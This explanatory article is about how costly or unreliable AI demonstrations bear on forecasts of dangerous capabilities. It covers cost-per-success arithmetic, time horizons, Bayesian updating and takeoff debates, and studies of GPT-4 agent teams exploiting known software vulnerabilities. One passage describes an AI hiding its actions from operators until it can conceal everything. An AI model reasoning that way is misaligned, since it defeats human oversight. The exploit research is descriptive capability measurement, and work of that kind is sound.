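# What inefficient proof-of-concept demonstrations imply about future dangerous AI capabilities

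## What a proof of concept is, and how its cost and reliability are measured

In artificial intelligence, a proof of concept is a demonstration that a system can do a task at least once under some conditions, whatever the cost or failure rate. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, often start from such demonstrations because new capabilities tend to be costly or unreliable at first. People who study AI risk disagree about how strongly a proof of concept suggests that the same capability will soon be cheap, reliable and widely available.

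When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, previewed its o3 model in December 2024, commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how quickly its cost would fall. Under Zach Stein-Perlman's post *o3* (2024), one commenter estimated the cost of o3's 25% score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The commenter multiplied o3's price per task on a different test, about $3,644, by the 280 to 290 problems in the set and got roughly $1 million, or $14,500 per correct answer, probably more than the right mathematician would charge. A second commenter argued that now that a system could solve such problems at all, algorithmic shortcuts would make the solutions orders of magnitude cheaper within months, and that OpenAI had presumably shown an unoptimised version for the headline. A sceptic replied that "it can be done for $1 million" is not strong evidence for "it can be done cheaply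 soon". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had not become a thousand times cheaper in five months, and neither had AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, in years. The second commenter answered that companies usually cut costs before they announce a model, but that o3 was an exception, so the easy savings still lay ahead. The sceptic doubted that GPT-4 had ever had a slower, costlier version before its announcement.

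The two sides agreed more than the exchange suggests. The sceptic expected AI to keep improving and found a fall in price plausible on other grounds, and prices for this kind of performance did later fall a long way. They disagreed about how much the $1 million run added to those grounds. Arguing about that precisely requires knowing exactly what the run consisted of and what it cost.

### What runs in a demonstration

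The demonstrations centre on a model, which is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer tunes these parameters by training the model on a huge body of text. Given some text, the model produces a continuation one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Training takes a great deal of computation but happens once. Each run of the finished model takes additional computation, called inference compute. A commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that a developer can spread the cost of training over every later use of the model, whereas each use adds its own inference cost.

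*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two ways to spend more inference compute on a task. A user can allow one long attempt, with room to explore and correct mistakes, or make many shorter attempts, any of which might succeed. The o3 preview made many attempts on ARC-AGI, a test made up of visual puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which used 172 times the compute.

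A model by itself only produces text. To repair a program or attack a network, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs its commands, returns the results and lets it keep notes over many steps. Evaluators also set a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens. This is far more than a model can take in at once, so in their main experiments the scaffold replaced older material with a summary written by the model whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens.

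Choosing such things well is part of elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a given model through prompts, tools, scaffolds, further training or larger budgets. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, does this. Its staff try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The whole process typically takes at least a week or two. Another team with other tools or more patience might get a different result from the same model, so a claim that a model "can" or "cannot" do something is incomplete without saying who set it up and how large a budget they gave it.

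### Expensive, unreliable or dependent on help

A proof of concept can be inefficient because it costs too much, as the o3 preview did, or because it usually fails. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, a leading model solved one cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs. A proof of concept can also depend on people, who might pick the target, correct the system's mistakes or carry out a step it cannot.

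All three can sometimes be measured in dollars. If users can keep trying and can tell when the system has worked, its unreliability just adds to the cost. Human help is harder to convert. An expert's hour has a wage, and Irregular asks evaluators to state what they spent on "helping the model" with tools or people as well as on the model itself. But that wage is only useful as a measure for someone who can hire the expert. A person who wants to build a weapon and knows no virologist cannot easily advertise for one, so a demonstration that needed a virologist's help may be out of reach however much they can spend.

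### Success rate and cost per success

The success rate is the share of attempts at a task that succeed under a stated budget. The cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If every attempt costs *c* and independently succeeds with probability *p*, a success takes 1/*p* attempts and costs *c*/*p* on average.

Suppose an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time. A success then takes 20 attempts on average and costs $200. But there is a 36% chance that 20 attempts all fail, and reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes 59 attempts, or $590. The $10 figure is realistic, since runs in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* cost about that much on average with a limit of 50 million tokens.

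The calculation assumes that recognising a success costs nothing. This is nearly true of a break-in, since the attacker either gets in or does not, but far from true of a proposed chemical synthesis. If checking each result costs $50, the same system costs $1,200 per success, most of it spent on checking. Without any check, the user has to rely on something like a vote. Commenters in the o3 thread passed on a rumour that o3 had done this, answering each puzzle repeatedly and submitting its most frequent answer. A vote succeeds only if the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one, which is much harder to achieve than being right one time in twenty.

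The other assumption is that failure does not harm the attacker. Irregular argues that this often holds for criminals who attack many systems at once, can retry each one and face little risk of punishment. But when a state agency targets one closely monitored network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and permanently close the route, so the chance of success in the first few tries matters more than the average cost.

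In Irregular's measurements, the cryptography challenge succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. A harder challenge, which involved exploiting a known flaw and moving through a network, succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18, or $965 per success. Its successful runs cost only $7.15 each, because a run stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs continue to the limit. Counting only the successful runs would therefore make the attack look more than a hundred times cheaper than it was. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) makes the broader criticism that tests of security agents usually measure peak ability under generous budgets, although in practice every reasoning step and tool call costs money.

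For a proof of concept, the estimate of cost per success can be very imprecise. One success in 20 attempts at $10 each gives the same $200, but the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%, which puts the cost per success anywhere from $40 to nearly $8,000. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent attempts solve it, which guards against a single lucky success. A proof of concept, as defined above, does not have to meet that standard. When no attempt succeeds, the cost per success cannot be calculated, and the useful figure is how much the testers spent before they gave up. Irregular notes that a task still unsolved after $10,000 of spending is different from one abandoned after $2.

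### Why the budget for each attempt matters

Both measures depend on when the evaluator cuts off an attempt. The table continues the example with invented figures. For simplicity, every attempt in it uses its full allowance.

| Limit per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.50 | 0.2% | $1,250 |
| $5 | 2% | $250 |
| $10 | 5% | $200 |
| $20 | 8% | $250 |
| $40 | 11% | $364 |

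When the limit is very small, almost every attempt ends before the system could have finished, so the spending produces almost no successes. Raising the limit lets some attempts succeed, and the cost per success drops. As the limit rises further, the extra money goes increasingly to attempts that cannot succeed because the model has already made a fatal error or met a problem it cannot solve at any budget. AISI expected this pattern, and both AISI and Irregular found it in their measurements on difficult challenges.

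Doubling the token limit lowers the cost per success only if it more than doubles the success rate. On its cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. A gain of three points more than doubles a success rate of 2% but not one of 5%, so the cost per success eventually rises even while the success rate is still increasing. Attempts that succeed early and stop soften this effect. The budget with the highest success rate is therefore usually not the one with the lowest cost per success, and a cost quoted at a single budget may be well above the lowest achievable. AISI recommends calculating the cost per success at several limits to find the minimum.

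### Time horizon

Cost per success describes one task. To compare models across many tasks, METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

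A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time, on average, on tasks that take a person two hours. Some readers took it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours, which METR (2026) set out to correct in January. AI systems are typically several times faster than people when they succeed. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying clearly helps with the mixed third. It may also help with some of the failures, since METR makes only six runs per task, and a system that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all six runs nearly three times out of four.

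The horizon also depends on the token budget. On AISI's cyber tasks, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours when the budget was increased from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million.

### From one success to a common capability

The argument that a capability shown once will become cheap, reliable and widely available depends on several separate claims, and people who reject the conclusion may reject different ones.

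1. The demonstration is valid. This has to be true of the test. The system did the task itself, without leaked answers or a person supplying the hard step, and the task resembles the dangerous one in the respects that make it difficult. The o3 preview had trained on public ARC-AGI puzzles, and commenters argued at length over how much of its score came from that.

2. Costs fall. This has to be true of the particular task at the particular level of performance, within the period that the forecast covers, and down to a price that the people in question can pay. A lower price per token is no use if the task still takes more tokens than they can afford. AISI words the claim cautiously: expensive capabilities "may become cheaper and more accessible over time".

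3. Reliability rises. This has to be true of repeated attempts at the same task, and how far the success rate must rise depends on the use. One commenter on o3 thought reliability the main reason that impressive models had replaced so few workers.

4. More effort draws more capability out of the same model. This has to be true of the gap between what the demonstrators managed and what somebody else could manage with a better scaffold, further training or a larger budget. If the demonstration relied on an expert, it also has to be true that software can take over the expert's part.

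5. The capability reaches people who would misuse it, and they can do the rest. This has to be true of the world outside the laboratory: whether the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it, whether safeguards on other models hold, and whether the remaining steps need materials or skills that few people have.

Not every forecast needs all five. Where retries are harmless and successes are easy to spot, lower costs can make up for low reliability. At ten cents an attempt, the system in the example still fails 95% of the time, but each success costs only $2 on average. Lower costs don't help an attacker who has only one chance at a well-defended target. A government may not need costs to fall, because it can pay today's price. McFadyen and colleagues also distinguish actors by their resources, treating results at high budgets as evidence about well-resourced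 actors and results at low budgets as evidence about everyone else.

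## How much a demonstration should change a forecast

A forecaster who hears about a proof of concept already has some idea of when the capability will become routine, meaning cheap and reliable enough for many people to use. The forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the news should change that forecast. The first step is to list the possibilities and give each one a probability before taking the news into account, called the prior. The forecaster then estimates how likely the news would have been if each possibility were true. Multiplying each prior by that estimate, and scaling the results so that they add up to 100%, gives the updated probabilities, or posteriors.

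Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a dangerous capability a 20% chance of becoming routine within two years, a 40% chance of taking two to ten years, and a 40% chance of taking longer. Then a laboratory demonstrates a crude version. If routine use were less than two years away, someone would probably have managed a crude version by now, so the forecaster puts the chance of seeing one at 80% in that case. The chance would be 30% if routine use were two to ten years away, and 5% if it were further off.

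| Capability becomes routine | Prior | Chance of a crude demonstration by now | Prior × chance | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 2 years | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 53% |
| In 2 to 10 years | 40% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 40% |
| Later | 40% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 7% |

The products add up to 0.30, and dividing each by 0.30 gives the posteriors. The chance of routine use within two years rises from one in five to slightly more than one in two.

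Now suppose everyone expected a crude demonstration by this date, because a team with enough money could produce one whether or not routine use was near. The three chances might then be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The same demonstration leaves the forecaster at 23%, 41% and 36%, almost where they started. It may be just as alarming as in the first case, but it moves the forecast less because it would not have surprised someone who expected slow progress.

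A surprising demonstration should change a forecast only if it was more likely on some views than on others. If the chances were 0.08, 0.03 and 0.005, the demonstration would be a tenth as likely on every view, but the posteriors would still be 53%, 40% and 7%, because only the ratios between the chances matter.

The more money and expert help a demonstration took, the more plausible it is that the same demonstration could have happened even if routine use were decades away. In the LessWrong dispute over o3, the sceptic denied that a $1 million result was strong evidence of a cheap one soon, and so was in effect saying that the $1 million result was about as likely whether or not a cheap one would soon follow.

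A single surprising result may also be luck. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how one forecaster there changed their mind about software engineering in early 2026. Two models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, had done much better than the forecaster expected. This was only a modest reason to update, since some models will always land above the trend. But the next model, Opus 4.6, also exceeded the forecaster's expectations. The forecaster had also seen AI complete very large programming tasks with only moderately sophisticated scaffolds, which made those demonstrations harder to attribute to unusual effort.

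### Failures that nobody reports

The calculation goes wrong if the forecaster ignores unreported failures. Twenty teams may have tried to produce the capability, with nineteen giving up without publishing and one publishing a success. Suppose the chances of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05 apply to each attempt and the attempts are independent. A forecaster who hears only about successes has learned that at least one attempt worked. If each of *n* attempts succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows.

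| Attempts made | Chance of at least one success (within 2 years / 2 to 10 / later) | Posterior (within 2 years / 2 to 10 / later) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 / 0.30 / 0.05 | 53% / 40% / 7% |
| 5 | 1.00 / 0.83 / 0.23 | 32% / 53% / 15% |
| 20 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.64 | 23% / 47% / 30% |
| 100 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 20% / 40% / 40% |

After a hundred attempts, at least one success was almost certain on any view, so the published success provides almost no evidence about timing. If all twenty teams in the third row had published and exactly one had succeeded, the forecast would shift later. The slowest view predicts one success in twenty, so the forecaster would be 98% confident that routine use was more than ten years away. A forecaster who mistook the published success for the only attempt would instead give a 53% chance of routine use within two years.

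Real cases are less extreme. Teams that work with the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so twenty attempts provide less evidence than twenty independent ones would. If one attempt genuinely succeeded, the system did the task, however many others failed. The failures are evidence only about how far it is from doing the task routinely.

Some AI results come from many attempts, and the number of attempts is reported. METR's RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine learning research. The best score at the end of 2024 came from letting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt each problem 128 times, for half an hour each time, and keeping the best attempt.

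Such a score should count only if a user could also pick out the best attempt. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) accepted the RE-Bench score because an automatic scorer identifies the best attempt and the attempts together cost less than human engineers. It excluded o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, because that score came from the best of five attempts. A working programmer generally can't see the hidden tests that would show which of the five was right.

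Developers might also hide successes, which would make the public record look too reassuring. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, analyses a survey in which many forecasters expected this. They thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition problems, because high scores would invite scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks they overestimated this reluctance, and that this partly explains why their Cybench forecasts were too low.

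### Whether a crude version comes first

The 0.8 in the example assumes that a capability close to routine use will usually have already appeared in crude form. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended a general version of this assumption in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the argument that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. That version would still have been worth having, so somebody will usually have built it.

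Christiano applied this reasoning to AI as a whole. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone would have profited from raising half as much to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. Christiano therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. According to Alexander, Christiano still thought there was about a one-in-three chance of a much more sudden change.

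Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, replied to the post in a discussion published by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He agreed that every invention has precursors but denied that they have a proportionate share of its effects. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 further splits but keeps growing if the average is 1.001, although the two reactors are almost identical. Similarly, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. Yudkowsky also asked which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions.

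Yudkowsky relied most on the example of chimpanzees and humans, who have similar brains but very different achievements. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI developers do select for usefulness, he argued, so they would quickly find any simple change that made their systems far more useful. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once. Alexander found Christiano's argument persuasive enough to put little weight on the analogy.

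For a single dangerous capability, the disagreement is about whether a system with most of the necessary ability can do something visible with it. A program that finds a few of the flaws in a piece of software has already done something people will notice. Yudkowsky gives the opposite example of an AI that wants to act without its operators' knowledge. If it can conceal only 95% of what it is doing, it has good reason to wait, so the operators may see nothing until it can conceal everything.

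Even if Christiano is right, his argument is about what came before successful technologies. It supports the 0.8 in the first row of the example, but it does not support a figure as low as the 0.05 in the last row, because crude versions may also be common among technologies that then stall for decades.

The time between an inefficient demonstration and a successor has ranged from years to decades. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search by the research group AI Impacts for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. One jump was the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. It ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Another was the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, which worked for about a month in 1858 and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. A second working cable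 followed eight years later.

Grace counted a jump as large if it equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Ten events clearly met that threshold, and 32% of the trends contained at least one. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. A thousand years of earlier work on explosives had raised that figure only from about 0.5 to 2. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large jump in any year. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, since the researchers picked many of the trends because someone suspected a jump.

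Some of the findings support Christiano's view. Secondary features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years per trend, including doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other measures. This is what one would expect if progress is smoother where more people are trying to achieve it. The two AI trends in the study were fairly smooth. Chess programs improved steadily, and the image-recognition system AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that AI is more prone to large jumps than other technologies, although it treats the question as open.

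But these results are less comforting to someone who wants a year or two of warning. The study counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress, and a jump worth three would be enough to skip the crude stage.

Grace also found that several jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until 1919, when they could first fly the whole distance. They then beat the fastest liners by a factor of about four. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks that someone who had followed the progress of rockets could have predicted it. A dangerous capability that needs several abilities at once may likewise seem absent until the last of them arrives, so forecasters should track each ability as well as the overall capability.

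A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of improvement, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a demonstration far above the trend is a reason to expect faster progress as well as a higher starting point.

### When nobody has demonstrated it

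If a demonstration would raise a forecast, its absence must lower it. In the first version of the example, with chances of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05, hearing of no demonstration lowers the probability of routine use within two years from 20% to 6%. In the second version, where everyone expected a demonstration, the probability falls to 9%, even though a demonstration would have raised it by only three points.

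This assumes that somebody tried seriously and would have published. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the absence of a demonstration lowers the first forecast from 20% to 14% instead of 6%. The absence of a demonstration is very weak evidence against a capability that no one has tested. Failures reported by several capable teams are much stronger evidence.

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives another reason not to be reassured by poor performance. Erdil argues that extrapolation predicts progress fairly well on tasks that AI can already do with minimal competence, but badly underestimates progress on tasks that it can barely do or cannot do at all. He points to a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do, which omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering, all prominent AI abilities by 2025. Economists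 in 2013 had also expected computers to remain limited to tasks whose rules a programmer could write down, a limit that language models later exceeded.

For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil starts from the human brain, which runs on the equivalent of roughly 10^15 operations per second and uses about 10^24 in its first thirty years. Developers can already match both figures, and on most tasks they can match the amount of data a person learns from, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

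Erdil assumes that finding such an algorithm will take between the computation the field has already used, at most about 10^30 operations, and 10^45, a ceiling on what evolution could have used. If the required amount is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten, a thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 covers three of the fifteen factors and gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the probability should be significantly higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computation.

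The number depends almost entirely on the assumed range, so it is weak evidence for any particular date. The historical argument is stronger, although Erdil chose cases where extrapolation had failed. If he is right, a proof of concept matters partly because extrapolation begins to be useful once one exists.

### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Published forecasts offer a partial test of this. In 2022 a tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some experts in the relevant fields and others "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. On four tests of AI, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was gold-medal performance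 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The same people were too optimistic about two technologies that already worked at high cost. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 (experts) or $4.50 (superforecasters) per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated, by a factor of at least thirty, how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Individual forecasters did no better overall than a simple extrapolation of existing trends. That result is only mild evidence against Erdil, because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rare events that did not happen.

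Epoch AI analysed a survey, conducted between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted the best scores that AI would achieve by the end of 2025.

| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%; 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
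| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%; 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = expert solution) | 0.60; 0.61 after o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Forecasters underestimated progress on two of the tests with low starting scores and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was already high. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, also overestimated progress on that test. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. These errors fit Erdil's argument, but five tests are too few to establish a pattern. Part of the error on Cybench also came from an outdated starting score. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured a model at 45%.

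OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, so the answers show how people reacted to an expensive demonstration. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was below 24%, and o3 exceeded that about a year early. The median forecast from people who answered afterwards was about 10% too high, according to Epoch AI. Its analyst admits to forecasting too high as well, having expected in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50%.

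The o3 result therefore corrected a large error in the forecasts and introduced a smaller one, though the comparison is imperfect because different people answered before and after. The demonstration was also less impressive than it looked, since Epoch AI's own highest score for o3 was about 18.7%. Later models could solve more of the problems, as the final score of 40.7% shows, but that score doesn't measure how much the solutions cost.

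Forecasts for 2026 have again tended to be too low. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, published new predictions on 14 January. By early March the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative, as Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) explains. Cotra also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, Cotra decided that this prediction had failed too, but Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says the case was more ambiguous than it first appeared.

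Many forecasters still expect progress to slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, opened on 20 April 2026, in which participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. These forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months. Redwood Research estimates that the 50% horizon doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. If the 80% horizon kept to that pace, it would reach nearly eight hours by the end of 2026, a level the median expert did not expect until 2030.

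## Whether a demonstration shows the capability it claims

The calculations in the previous section assumed that a laboratory had produced a crude version of the capability. Sometimes it has produced something that only looks like one. A student who solves two of ten algebra problems has a weak ability in algebra that practice will probably strengthen, but one who copies all ten answers from the back of the book scores higher without doing any algebra and will be stuck on the first problem with no printed answer.

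A demonstration shows a weak form of a capability if the system did the step that makes the task hard, even if it did so slowly or rarely. If a person or a published answer supplied that step, the demonstration should hardly change a forecast. Five questions help distinguish the two cases.

1. Who chose the tasks? Researchers need tasks that they can set up and check, and those tend to be well documented. A success on such a task is still real, but the success rate describes the chosen tasks and may be much higher than the rate on the ones an attacker would face.

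2. What help did the system get? A scaffold that works on every task is part of the system, and other people can build one like it. A hint given when the system is stuck is different, because the person giving it has to know the next step.

3. Was the answer already public? A model may have seen the answer in training or may find it with a web search. Researchers guard against the first by choosing problems published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. That does nothing about the second.

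4. How many tries did it take? The chance of at least one success in five tries can be up to five times the success rate per try.

5. Was the target defended? Test systems seldom have anyone watching for an intruder or undoing what the intruder has done.

A bad answer to one of these questions usually means that the system showed a narrower capability than the headline suggests. The demonstration can still be useful, because the narrower capability may be dangerous too.

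### GPT-4 and fifteen known vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider make it do something its makers did not intend, and an exploit is a working way of using the flaw. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) tested AI agents on flaws that were already public but that some users would not yet have fixed. Of the 15 flaws, 14 came from CVE, a public catalogue of known flaws, and one came from a 2017 academic paper. All were in open-source software, because the researchers had to rebuild each vulnerable system in isolation. They dropped flaws they could not reproduce.

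Their agent took only 91 lines of code. It gave a model a web browser, a command line, file editing, a code interpreter, web search and the public description of each flaw. With GPT-4 as the model, it exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%, at least once in five tries. Its success rate per run was 40%. GPT-3.5, eight open-weight models and two popular vulnerability scanners exploited none, although the researchers could not run the scanners on several of the flaws. The comparison shows a wide gap between GPT-4 and weaker models, but it left out the leading models from Anthropic and Google, so it does not show that only GPT-4 could exploit the flaws.

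Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%). It identified the correct flaw in five cases but failed to exploit four of them. If the description had only told the agent where to look, the agent should have exploited more of the flaws it found by itself. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the description gave the agent more than the flaw's location, or led it to something that did.

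A run cost $3.52 on average, which at a 40% success rate comes to $8.80 per exploit. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, and stressed that the figures were rough. The $8.80 covers only the model's tokens, not the cost of finding a vulnerable target or the time the researchers spent checking by hand whether each attack had worked.

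The cost of a success also depends heavily on whether the agent is given the flaw's description. Without it, the agent exploited one of 15 flaws in five tries at each, so between one and five of its 75 runs succeeded. It took nearly as many steps as it did with the description, so if each run cost about the same, a success without the description cost between $53 and $264.

### The objection that the agent copied

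Ten days later, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a rebuttal, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). Rohlf reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to each exploit, often on a page that was the first result of a Google search. Rohlf argued that because the agent could search the web, it was probably retrieving these exploits and fitting them together. In Rohlf's view, this made the agent useful automation but did not show that GPT-4 could devise an attack.

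Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, and the agent exploited nine of those. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have memorised the exploits, but the agent could still have looked them up. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, GPT-4 failed to exploit it because the description omitted a detail that the public exploits contain. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request and did not release their code or the agent's output, so outsiders could not check what the agent had looked up.

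Copying ready-made exploits can't explain every success. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found exploits for only 11, so at least two successes were on flaws for which Rohlf had found no exploit. However, one of these was the flaw that academics had already described in the 2017 paper. The nine other models had the same tools and failed every time, so most of the models tested couldn't turn even published material into a working attack. Rohlf's own trial covered only one flaw.

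Testing an agent with the description but no web search would have shown whether GPT-4 could write an exploit from the description alone. Fang and colleagues instead reported an experiment in which they removed the description and left the rest of the agent unchanged. Rohlf was therefore right that the paper did not establish this ability, though it did show that GPT-4 could often carry out an attack when instructions were probably available online. That matters in practice because criminals can also search the web and many systems stay unpatched for a long time. But someone who could already run a few published lines of code gains mainly speed and scale from such an agent.

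### What the later paper added

The lead author did not reply to a message about the paper from the technology site The Stack, and the authors do not seem to have answered Rohlf directly. Their next paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), dealt with part of the objection. This time they used 14 flaws in web software, all published after GPT-4's cutoff, withheld the descriptions, and checked by hand that the agents did not look the flaws up.

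They also replaced the single agent with a team. A planning agent explored the website and passed instructions to a manager, which chose among six other agents. Most of these specialised in one type of flaw, and the researchers gave each of them five or six documents to read.

| Test | At least one success in 5 tries | Success rate per run | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues, one agent, with description | 87% | 40% | $8.80 |
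| The same, without description | 7% | 1% to 7% | $53 to $264 |
| Zhu and colleagues, one agent, without description | about 21% | about 4% | not given |
| The same, team of agents | 42% | 18% | $24.40 |

Using a team of agents accounts for only part of the rise from 7% to 42%, because a single agent also did better on the second set of flaws than on the first. On the same flaws, the team exploited twice as many as a single agent within five tries, and its success rate per run was roughly four times as high.

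The researchers still gave the agents a good deal of help. They selected flaws that they could exploit themselves and supplied details such as a user account where an attack needed one. Removing the documents cut the success rate per run by about half, although an attacker could collect similar documents. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted that the models were not discovering new vulnerabilities (Schneier, 2024, *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*). People already knew about these flaws, but the agents did not, so they had to do much of what discovering a new flaw would require. However, every website in the test contained an exploitable flaw. The $24.40 therefore excludes what a real attacker would pay to search websites that have none.

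The team of agents thus had a weak form of the capability Rohlf had disputed. The agents were unreliable, and the researchers had chosen favourable targets, but if their check was sound, the agents were not copying. Outsiders have to trust that check, because Zhu and colleagues, too, withheld their code and prompts.

By 2026 there was little doubt that AI models were getting better at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, built 8 working exploits by itself from 18 recent Firefox security patches. In *ExploitGym*, a set of exploitation tests, leading models sometimes succeeded even with widely used defences switched on. Fang and colleagues had predicted in April 2024 that planning and teams of agents would raise the success rate, and their next paper confirmed this.

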